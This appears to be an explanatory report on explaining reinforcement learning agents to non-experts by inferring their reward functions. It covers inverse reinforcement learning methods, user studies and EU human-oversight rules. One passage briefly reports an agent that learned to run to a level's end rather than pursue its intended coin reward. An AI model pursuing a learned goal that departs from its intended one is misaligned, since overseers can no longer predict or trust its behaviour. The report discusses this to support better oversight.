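# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents to Non-Experts by Their Inferred Rewards and Goals

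## Agents, rewards and explanations: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring a higher total score. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robot control, energy storage and driving, and companies use a form of it to help train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training usually produces a neural network, a long list of numbers that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, but almost nobody can tell what the agent will do next by reading those numbers.

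Explainable reinforcement learning studies how to make such agents understandable. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from the field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreement even on how to classify them. One approach explains an agent by its goal. Researchers observe what the agent does, look for a scoring rule that would account for its behaviour, and convey that rule to people in numbers, pictures, demonstrations or words. The search for the rule is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses the training problem, working from behaviour to scoring rule.

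The people who need such explanations are often non-experts who use an agent, supervise it or live with its effects, but have no training in machine learning. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of someone with a new robot vacuum cleaner who has to decide how much of the floor to tidy. It would help the owner to know what trade-offs the machine makes, in this case how much clutter it will drive through before it avoids an area, whereas the network's numbers would be of no use.

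*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) equates an agent's goal with the reward function that the agent maximises over time. This report uses the word "goal" for convenience, and it need not imply that a machine wants anything.

### States, actions and policies

In an invented example that illustrates the terms, a delivery robot moves across a grid of cells to bring a parcel to a door. It loses 1 point for every step and a further m points for every muddy cell it enters, and it receives a bonus on delivery. It can take either a muddy route, which has 4 steps and crosses 2 muddy cells, or a dry route, which has 8 steps and crosses none. The value of m is left unspecified because someone watching the robot would have to infer it.

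A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what happens next. For the delivery robot, the map, the robot's cell and whether it still carries the parcel would be enough. An *action* is a move available in a state. The robot can move one cell up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Under some policies, the agent always takes the same action in a given state, while others give each action a probability.

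On a small grid, an engineer could print the robot's whole policy as one arrow per cell, and the robot would need little explanation. Most agents have too many possible inputs for anyone to list an action for each. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on mazes of only 8 by 8 cells, but each agent received its maze as a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or nearly 50,000 numbers.

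People who watch an agent see a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one run. A trajectory shows what the policy does only in the states that the run visited. Someone who watches the delivery robot take the dry route learns nothing directly about what it would do if a fallen tree blocked that route. Agents are hard to explain in large part because people watch only a few runs, which don't show the whole policy.

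### Rewards, returns and Q-values

A *reward function* scores states, or actions taken in states. The agent's training pushes it towards a high total over the whole run, the *return*, so a single costly step can be worth taking. Most formulations also discount: they multiply each later reward by a further factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it sets how far ahead the consequences of an action matter. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out, an agent with γ at 0 would consider nothing beyond the immediate reward. The delivery example sets γ to 1, so that a point counts the same whenever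 it comes.

The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy can choose the action with the highest Q-value without further planning. But a Q-value explains little, because it combines time, mud and the delivery bonus in one figure. A supervisor who reads that "left" scores 5.2 and "right" 4.9 cannot tell why "left" scores higher.

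Reward functions are easier to explain when they have a simple form, and much of the research assumes the simplest one, a weighted sum:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ (phi) is a *feature*, a measurable aspect of the situation, and each w is a *weight*, the number that sets how much the feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The delivery robot's reward has three features: whether it has taken a step, entered mud or delivered the parcel. Their weights are −1, −m and the size of the bonus. Without discounting, a trajectory's score depends only on how often each feature occurs in it. The muddy route has 4 steps, 2 muddy cells and 1 delivery, while the dry route has 8 steps, no muddy cells and 1 delivery.

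Published examples are similar. Lee and colleagues use a delivery robot whose weights are in the proportion −3 for mud, +3.5 for recharging the battery and −1 for each action. Only the proportions matter, since doubling every weight would leave the best route unchanged. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, with features for distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and how upright the cup is.

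A weighted sum is only as easy to understand as its features. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to a language model's answers, but its features are unnamed quantities produced by a neural network, so their weights explain little to anyone. A weighted sum also handles conditions poorly. If mud mattered only when the parcel was fragile, separate weights on "mud" and "fragile" could not express this, and somebody would have to add "mud with a fragile parcel" as another feature.

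### The training reward and the reward that behaviour implies

The *training reward* is the reward function that engineers used to train the agent. An *inferred reward* is a reward function reconstructed from the agent's behaviour. The two can differ, and both matter, even when the engineers have the training reward on file and could share it.

The training reward may not explain the agent, for several reasons. A policy can score well in training while following a different rule from the intended one, if both rules produce the same behaviour there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a case in which an agent earned its reward only by collecting a coin, which usually lay at the end of a game level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. A printout of the training reward would have described the training accurately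 but not what the agent had learned to do. The training reward also does not always determine what an agent does in new surroundings. Brown and Young's agents showed largely consistent preferences between pairs of objects in a maze, although nothing in their training had required such preferences.

Sometimes the training reward is unreadable too. Companies often train language models on human feedback. People compare answers, a second neural network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) treats the opacity of that learned reward as a central weakness of the method. Printing the reward network would not explain the language model, because both networks are unreadable.

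Even with a correct and readable reward function, a person still has to work out what the agent will do. If the penalty is m for crossing mud and 1 for each step, they have to plan the route in their head to predict that the agent will go round by the gate. Lee and colleagues doubt that people can do this precisely, especially when there are many features or when a feature is hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, raise the same worry about showing people every feature and weight.

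An inferred reward helps with the mismatch between training and behaviour because it is inferred from what the agent does. It can also help with unreadable training rewards if the researcher looks for a reward with understandable features. It does not address the planning problem. It also adds uncertainty, since more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour.

### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the robot turned left at this corner. A *global* explanation describes the policy as a whole, for example how the robot generally deals with mud. Saulières traces these terms to an earlier survey by Puiutta and Veith and places between them the explanation of a particular sequence of interactions, such as one complete delivery. Explanations are also classified by timing, and *TREX* (2026) sets out the usual terms. In *intrinsic* explanation,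 engineers build the agent in a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. In *post-hoc* explanation, a separate method interprets an opaque agent after training.

An inferred reward is normally a global, post-hoc explanation. It covers decisions that nobody has watched, at least if the agent keeps behaving in the same way. It can also support local explanations. For example, a supervisor who knows roughly how heavily the reward penalizes mud can understand why the robot took a detour at one corner. It is harder to build a global explanation from local ones. Even a hundred explanations of single turns explain the policy only if someone has picked the turns well and the reader can see what they have in common.

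Sanneman and Shah instead classify explanations by what the person is shown. *Feature space* explanations present features and their weights, and may include all of them, only the most important, or several merged into a broader concept. *Policy space* explanations present behaviour, such as the best or worst run under the reward, or a selection of the agent's choices in important states. For the delivery robot, "one muddy cell costs as much as m steps" is a feature space explanation, and a short film of the robot skirting a puddle is a policy space explanation. Both are meant to convey which features count, how much, and what that means in practice. The viewer has to work out the behaviour from a list of weights, or the weights from a handful of filmed runs. In 2021 Sanneman and Shah expected feature space explanations to work better in simple settings and policy space explanations in complicated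 ones, and proposed an experiment to test this.

This distinction differs from the one between local and global explanations. For example, reward decomposition splits the return expected from an action into named parts. Saulières groups it with explanations of single actions, while Sanneman and Shah place it in policy space because it attaches the parts to particular choices in particular states. A chart of these parts for one of the delivery robot's decisions would be local and tied to behaviour, but it would include steps, mud and bonus, just as a table of weights does.

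### Three uses of inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function with which to build a capable agent. Neither motive was to explain a machine that had already been trained. But they also remarked that a reward function often describes behaviour more concisely than a policy does, and using IRL for explanation depends on this. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a driver crossing a city. A copy of the driver's policy is a long list of turns at particular junctions. A reward function might simply be a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which also applies at junctions the driver never reached.

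Research on explanation now uses IRL for three purposes, and papers use the phrase "inferring the reward" for all three. The purposes differ in whose behaviour is the evidence and in who or what does the inferring.

To explain a trained agent, researchers use an algorithm to infer its reward from its behaviour. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) made an early attempt in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a program that summarised news articles. They trained a second network to tell the program's word choices from those of an untrained copy, used this network's output as the inferred reward, and averaged that reward over types of word. Possessive words such as "whose" had some of the highest averages. The inferred reward may not have captured the original well. On a standard measure of overlap with human summaries, the original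 program scored 42.8, and a copy trained on the inferred reward scored 14.2. A ranking of parts of speech also seems of little use to a newspaper reader.

Later work has applied IRL to large language models, though *IR$^3$* (2026) notes that it has seen limited use for auditing them after training. Bou and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after training that made it less toxic. They inferred a range of reward functions that could explain the change and measured how uncertain the result was. They had chosen the training reward themselves, so they could check the inferred rewards against it, which an auditor of someone else's model usually cannot do.

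Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to model how a person interprets a robot's behaviour. They already know the robot's reward function and want to predict what the observer will conclude about it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* lends this idea some plausibility outside robotics by describing how people read each other's intentions as a kind of everyday IRL. Lee and colleagues use the model to choose demonstrations. A person who sees their robot take two extra steps to avoid a muddy cell can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. That person may then expect long detours everywhere, so a useful next demonstration would show the robot driving straight through the mud. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) continues this work by adding deliberately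 poor demonstrations and prompts that ask learners to explain their beliefs about the robot. If the model of the observer is wrong, the demonstrations may teach the wrong lesson even though the robot's reward function is right.

*Learning from people, then explaining what was learned.* In the remaining case, the agent infers the reward from a person's behaviour. For this setting, Sanneman and Shah suggest that the agent report its current estimate of the reward, so that the person can see the gaps and teach more efficiently. Such a gap arises with the robot arm and the coffee cup if the demonstrator's movements pass the laptop at widely varying distances. The demonstrator may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to attend to it, and the robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations alone. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot look for features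 that vary widely across demonstrations, name the doubtful one in a sentence, and ask for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

They tested the explanation on 12 people, who taught a real robot arm under three conditions. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test runs. When the robot gave no guidance or only acted out what it had learned so far, the learned reward got slightly worse, by 0.018 and 0.016 respectively. The differences were statistically significant but small. The participants had moderate experience of operating robots, and the experimenters made sure the robot always named the right feature. The study measured how well people taught a robot that was still learning, not whether they could predict what a fully trained one would do.

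## What people without technical training need from an explanation

People with no training in machine learning may be experts in something else. A warehouse operator often knows the building better than the engineers who trained its robots, and a nurse whose patients use automated insulin pumps knows far more about diabetes than the pump's programmers. How much such people need to know about an agent depends on what they have to decide: whether to rely on it, wait, correct it or stop it.

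### Relying, waiting, correcting and stopping

Suppose a trained agent sets the doses of a patient's insulin pump, and the patient has to decide whether to rely on it overnight. It would help to know what the agent trades off, such as how much high blood sugar it allows to avoid a dangerous low. The patient also needs to know when the agent tends to do badly, for instance after heavy exercise. A description of the goal does not cover this, because an agent can pursue a suitable goal badly.

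When an autonomous vehicle stops, its passengers may have to decide whether to wait. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used an animated clip of a car that stops behind a truck and stays there while the truck squeezes between parked cars. A passenger might wonder whether the car had a reason to stop or had broken down. They would need to know why the car has stopped and what should make it move again. Then, if the truck has gone and the car still hasn't moved, they can tell that something is wrong.

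Someone teaching a robot needs to know which part of its learned reward is wrong, in terms that suggest how to correct it. "Distance to the laptop" is useful because the teacher can demonstrate the right distance. An operator who may have to stop a machine needs to know what it is about to do, how much time is left, and whether stopping is safer than carrying on. In the fast lane of a motorway, for example, stopping may not be safer. Knowing the machine's goal helps the operator mainly beforehand, by showing which situations to watch for.

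Little direct evidence shows which of these needs people feel most. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 382 people why they would want an explanation of a self-driving car's behaviour, with options such as finding out what it would do next or checking that they had understood it. They published the replies with their data but did not analyse them.

### Why people explain behaviour by goals

One theory in cognitive science, *inverse planning*, describes how people work out what someone is trying to do. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set it out in 2009. An observer assumes that the person they are watching plans reasonably well, considers what that person would do under each possible goal, and favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. Bayes' rule expresses this as

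P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(goal) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand. To calculate how likely an action is under a goal, models often use

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−C / T)

where C is the cost of the best plan that begins with that action. T, the "temperature", sets how often the actor departs from the best plan. At a low temperature the actor almost always chooses the cheapest plan.

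In an invented example, the delivery robot stands in a corridor with a door at each end, and the observer thinks each door is equally likely to be its destination. Each step has a reward of -1, and a step in the wrong direction makes the trip 2 steps longer. With T at 2, the robot steps right with probability 0.73 if it is heading for the right-hand door and 0.27 if it is heading for the left-hand one. After one step to the right, the observer should put the chance that the robot is heading for the right-hand door at 73%, and after two steps to the right, at 88%.

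The calculation closely resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but here it is a theory of how an observer infers the agent's goal. It also suggests how observers go wrong. Someone who assumes the agent plans competently will see a purpose in a wrong turn caused by a faulty sensor. Readers may already have decided what the agent's goal is before they see an explanation, so the explanation may have to change their minds.

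Gyevnar and colleagues studied whether people explain self-driving cars by goals too. They showed 54 people in the United States short clips of traffic from above and told them where one blue car was heading. Half read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. For each clip, participants described what the car did, explained why it acted that way to reach its goal and what had influenced it, and suggested a change to the scene that would have made it act differently. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained wording about purpose. However, the researchers counted these with a keyword search, and the most common match, "wait to", is only weak evidence that the writer was thinking about the car's goal.

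The 382 people in the second study then rated 986 of the explanations, not including the plain descriptions. The more a rater thought an explanation addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better and more trustworthy they found it. This perceived goal content predicted the ratings better than how much the explanation covered other road users or the road layout. But the same people judged both goal content and quality, so a rater who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on both.

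Comparing the questions gives less support for explaining by goals. Answers about the car's goal scored slightly higher than answers about changes to the scene, but so did answers about what had influenced the car, by almost the same margin. People seem to like explanations that mention goals, but they may not prefer them to explanations that mention ordinary causes. Also, 73% of the explanations mixed at least two kinds.

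Explanations written about the self-driving car did not differ measurably from the others in how much goal language they contained or how much raters liked them.

Goals also stay the same when circumstances change, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out, so a passenger who knows the destination can make sense of an unexplained detour. But the study collected only ratings and did not test whether goal explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do.

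### The risk of reading human motives into a machine

The *intentional stance*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People take this stance when they say a car "doesn't want to start", which is usually harmless. But using such language in explanations may lead people to expect the system to have other human qualities as well.

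Suppose a self-driving car's reward function penalises collisions only with objects that its vision system labels as pedestrians, and the system often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs. If the car stops for someone on foot and displays "I wanted to avoid the pedestrian", the explanation is correct for that stop. But a passenger could reasonably, and wrongly, conclude from it that the car will take care around people in general, including those in wheelchairs.

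Gyevnar and colleagues raise a different worry about responsibility. After an accident, a company could draw attention away from the car's designers by describing the car's actions as if a person had chosen them. Designers may also unintentionally encourage readers to treat a machine as human, and the researchers consider the effects very hard to predict. Their finding that people like goal language as much for machines as for humans doesn't resolve this worry, since people may also like explanations that mislead them.

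An explanation can describe a goal without suggesting a human motive. For example, "The car slows down when its sensors detect a pedestrian, even if the trip takes longer" gives the purpose, the trade-off, and the sensors on which both depend. It is longer and less friendly than "I wanted to avoid the pedestrian", but it gives the passenger a better idea of when the car might fail to stop.

### How much a person can take in

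Researchers who study how people operate machines use the term *situation awareness* for knowing what is going on around you and what matters in it. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) applies Mica Endsley's standard three-level model, in which a person *perceives* the elements of a situation, *comprehends* what they mean and *projects* what will happen next. The delivery robot's supervisor might perceive that it has turned away from the direct route, comprehend that it is avoiding mud, and project that the detour will delay its arrival by four steps.

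*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) pairs the three levels with the questions "What?", "Why?" and "What if?". An inferred goal mainly answers "Why?", so the reader still has to work out what the agent will do next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) treats helping people make that prediction as the purpose of explanations at the level of projection. A passenger deciding whether to wait may therefore get more from "the car will move when the truck has passed" than from an accurate list of everything in the car's reward function.

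Researchers often measure situation awareness by questioning people at several points during a task, for example about what a machine is doing and what it will do next. But according to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), even operators with excellent awareness sometimes make bad decisions. A later section therefore covers separately whether explanations lead people to intervene correctly.

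*Mental workload* is the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those a person has available. A widely used model divides these resources into separate pools, partly by how a person receives information. A driver watching the road may therefore find a spoken sentence easier to take in than a chart. Sanneman and colleagues review studies in which some explanations reduced workload by giving people critical information, others increased it, and others made little difference. A later section reports workload measurements for explanations of reward functions.

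A complete explanation can be worse than a partial one, mainly because of workload. Sanneman and colleagues note that a person given too much information may process only some of it, or none. For example, a supervisor with ten seconds to read a list of 20 weights might get through only the first five and miss the penalty for entering the loading bay on line 12. The supervisor would learn more from a list of five weights that included that penalty.

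A partial explanation may leave out the wrong things. One compromise is to merge related features, so that mud, gravel and ice become "rough ground". Sanneman and colleagues use information theory to find groupings that simplify the features while preserving as much information as possible about the reward. But if ice carries a much larger penalty than mud, a supervisor who reads only "rough ground" won't know to expect a long detour around ice.

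### Explaining an action by its chance of success

Another way to shorten an explanation is to replace the agent's Q-value with the probability that an action will succeed. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) proposed this for people who do not know what a Q-value is, and called for tests with people who had no machine learning experience. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) then reported a trial with 228 online participants.

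The participants saw four robots: one crossing a simple island map, one moving between simulated rooms, an arm sorting coloured objects, and a real Nao robot (a small humanoid) finding its way to a table. For each of eight actions, they saw the situation before and after, a question put to the robot, and the robot's answer. The answer gave either a Q-value or a probability, chosen at random. For example, the robot in the simulated rooms said it had moved right either because the action had "a Q-value of 0.621" or because it had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Participants rated each answer's usefulness from 0 to 10. They rated the probabilities higher than the Q-values, and with less variation. They also preferred answers that compared the robot's action with an alternative.

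That preference does not necessarily conflict with the lower ratings for "counterfactual" explanations in the driving study, because the two studies used the word differently. Cruz and colleagues compared the robot's action with another it could have taken, whereas Gyevnar and colleagues asked how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently. The robot's comparisons are closer to the driving study's question about goals, which was why the car had taken these actions "over different actions".

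The trial was an easy test because the alternative explanation, a bare Q-value, means almost nothing to most people. Participants also watched and gave ratings without having to use the answers, and none of the answers described the robot's trade-offs. A probability of success might help someone decide whether to rely on a robot, but it would not show someone teaching the robot what to correct.

The percentages can also mislead. One of the two methods that supplied probabilities for the trial estimates them from Q-values:

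P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

Here R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the method limits results to between 0 and 1. If R is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives a success probability of 89.7%. But discounting lowers the Q-value of a distant goal even when success is certain. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward arrives after 22 more steps, the Q-value is about a tenth of that reward, and the formula gives about 50%. A reader would think the robot fails half the time, when the figure is low only because the goal is far away.

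Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted in a survey, only 55 (23%) included a user study. The survey's section on "needs" covers those of the research field, such as more comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies and dedicated interfaces. The survey recommends involving domain experts, developers and lay people in designing explanations, but does not report what any of them need.

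### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act does specify some needs, at least for people whose job is to oversee an AI system. Its Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

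- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

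These duties correspond fairly closely to the decisions to rely on a system, correct it or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require an explanation of a system's goals or reward function. It concerns the people whom an organisation assigns to oversight, so a passenger or patient without that role would benefit only indirectly.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates will generally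 have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

The same regulation moved machinery, including many industrial robots, to a separate regime. The European Commission must update the EU's machinery rules with requirements that reflect the AI Act's, including human oversight. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

It is still unclear how to check whether overseers understand a system well enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, and when they know enough about a system's limitations. A company could fully explain a robot's reward function to its operators and still have no agreed way to show that they understood it.

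## Inferring a reward from what an agent does

To explain an agent's trade-offs to an overseer, someone must first work out what they are. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm infers them from a record of the agent's behaviour and a description of its surroundings. It searches a family of reward functions and returns one or more that fit the behaviour. The main methods use different criteria for fit, so they can return different reward functions from the same evidence.

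### What goes in and what comes out

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a standard version of the problem. The researcher supplies the agent's policy, a list of features, the discount factor, and a model of the environment, which gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The unknowns are the feature weights and the value of each state, which is the agent's expected return from that state. In practice, researchers often have only some trajectories, not the whole policy.

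For the delivery robot, the evidence is one run along the dry route, and the environment model is the map, which includes the muddy route the robot didn't take. Someone who had only a video of the robot taking 8 steps could infer nothing about mud, because they wouldn't know a shorter route existed.

The algorithm also takes the features as input, so it cannot identify a reason that nobody listed. If the robot avoids the muddy route because of a steep slope beside it, an algorithm given only steps, mud and deliveries as features will attribute the detour to mud.

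### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts from the assumption that the agent acts optimally, and describes every reward function for which that would be true. If rewards depend only on the state, the condition is that for every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the policy takes, V(s′) is the value of the next state s′, and each sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the reward for the current state cancels out because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

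Doubling every reward doubles every value, and adding two reward functions adds their values. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and ordinary optimisation software can solve thousands of these inequalities together.

The delivery robot needs only one inequality. If b is the delivery bonus, the dry route returns b − 8 and the muddy route returns b − 4 − 2m. The dry route is better when

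b − 8 > b − 4 − 2m, or m > 2.

The routes tie when m is exactly 2. The bonus cancels when the routes are compared, so the robot's choice reveals nothing about it. The choice also puts no upper limit on m, because a penalty of 300 explains the detour as well as a penalty of 3.

Different rewards can fit an agent's behavior even when its whole policy is known. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with a small grid of white and shaded cells, where the agent's action in every cell is known. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the policy implies that the reward for a white cell is zero or negative, and that the penalty for a shaded cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. Any reward weights that meet those two conditions would produce the same policy.

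To choose one reward function from the range, Ng and Russell's program maximises the gap in value between the best action and the next best, summed over all states, while favouring small rewards, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Maximising the gap rules out the useless solution in which every reward is zero and all actions are equally good. But scaling up the rewards always widens the gap, so the program also needs a cap on their size, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain.

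A simplified version for the delivery robot shows how much these settings matter. The gap between the routes is 2m − 4, and the program subtracts λm to discourage large penalties, with λ (lambda) chosen by the researcher. If λ is below 2, the total keeps rising with m, so the program returns whatever cap the researcher set. If λ is above 2, the program returns m = 2, the smallest value allowed. If the cap is 10, an operator might be told that "one muddy cell is as bad as ten steps". But the robot's behaviour is evidence only that a muddy cell is worse than two steps, and the ten comes from the cap.

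Assuming optimal behaviour also makes the inferred reward sensitive to rare choices. If the robot takes the muddy route on 1 run in 20, both routes must be optimal, which is possible only if m is exactly 2. That value poorly describes a robot that nearly always avoids mud. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes a version that lets the behaviour violate an inequality but adds a penalty when it does. Another approach assumes from the start that the agent sometimes makes poor choices.

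### Allowing for imperfect choices

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every possible trajectory τ (tau) a probability that rises with its total reward R(τ):

P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

Two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. When β (beta) is 1, each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. β is the inverse of the temperature in the previous section's model of how people infer goals, so a high β describes an agent that rarely departs from the best plan. Ziebart and colleagues left β out of their formula because multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect.

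The method is called "maximum entropy" because its formula gives the mixture of routes that matches the average number of steps and muddy cells the researcher observed, and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. Many other mixtures could match those averages, but some would make particular routes more likely for no reason that the features explain.

The algorithm starts with guessed weights and works out how often each feature would occur if those weights were correct. It compares these expected counts with the observed ones, adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, and repeats until the counts match. To compute the expected counts, it works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the agent would visit each state. This avoids listing every route, which would take too long because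 the number of routes grows exponentially with their length.

For the delivery robot, assume that β is 1, that a step costs 1 point, and that the two routes are the only ones. The probability of the dry route is then

P(dry) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 2m))

Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries and takes the muddy route on 12 of them, crossing an average of 0.24 muddy cells per delivery. When m is 3, the formula gives the muddy route the same 12% probability, so the algorithm would return a penalty of about 3.

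If all 100 deliveries took the dry route, the algorithm would never converge. Every finite penalty implies at least a small chance of going through mud, so a larger penalty always fits the deliveries slightly better, and m grows without limit. Researchers have to keep m finite with a cap or a preference for small weights, as they did with the earlier method.

Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using location records from 12 weeks of driving. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

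They also converted the weights into seconds to show how much extra driving time a turn or a mile of local road was worth to the drivers. This is close to a usable explanation, but it depends on having just 22 features with familiar names. By contrast, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. That function improved route recommendations by 16% to 24%, but it has too many parameters to read as a list of trade-offs.

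The 2008 formula works best when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are partly random, the formula tends to model the agent as more willing to take risks than it is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 by counting the randomness in the agent's choices but not in its surroundings.

### Probabilities for competing rewards

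Maximum-entropy IRL normally returns one set of weights, so we can't tell how many others would fit the agent's behavior almost as well. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead calculates a probability for each possible reward function, using Bayes' rule as in the previous section but with reward functions in place of goals. A reward function's probability before anyone watches the agent is its *prior*, and its probability afterwards is its *posterior*.

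Suppose an observer of the delivery robot thinks that m could be 1, 3 or 5 and considers each equally likely. The robot then takes the dry route once. With β at 1, the formula for P(dry) gives:

| Mud penalty m | Advantage of dry route (2m − 4) | P(dry) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

Each posterior is P(dry) divided by the sum of all three values. The observer can nearly rule out a penalty of 1, because the dry route would then have been a mistake. But the run barely distinguishes 3 from 5, because both make the dry route sensible. An honest explanation for an operator would be that the robot will almost certainly take a detour of more than two steps to avoid a muddy cell, but how much more is not yet known.

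These probabilities depend on which penalties the observer considers and how erratic they think the robot is. If they had also considered a penalty of 7, the same behaviour would have given 5 a posterior of 0.33 instead of 0.50. If they had thought the robot much more erratic, with β at 0.1, the posteriors would have been 0.27, 0.33 and 0.39, so they would have learned little from the run.

Researchers can use the prior to encode what they know about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggested one prior that gives most states rewards near zero, and another for tasks with a few valuable goal states. They also proved that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero. The older method therefore also relies on a prior, although users may not notice it.

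With thousands of states, no one can list all the possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used an algorithm that moves from one to another. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function, checks whether the best policy has changed, and accepts or rejects the proposal based on how probable the new reward function is compared with the current one. The reward functions it passes through form a sample from the posterior. Working out the best policy for each new reward function is slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is faster because it moves among Q-values and calculates the rewards from them, which is much easier than calculating Q-values from rewards. This also allows the method to handle continuous states, such as positions and speeds.

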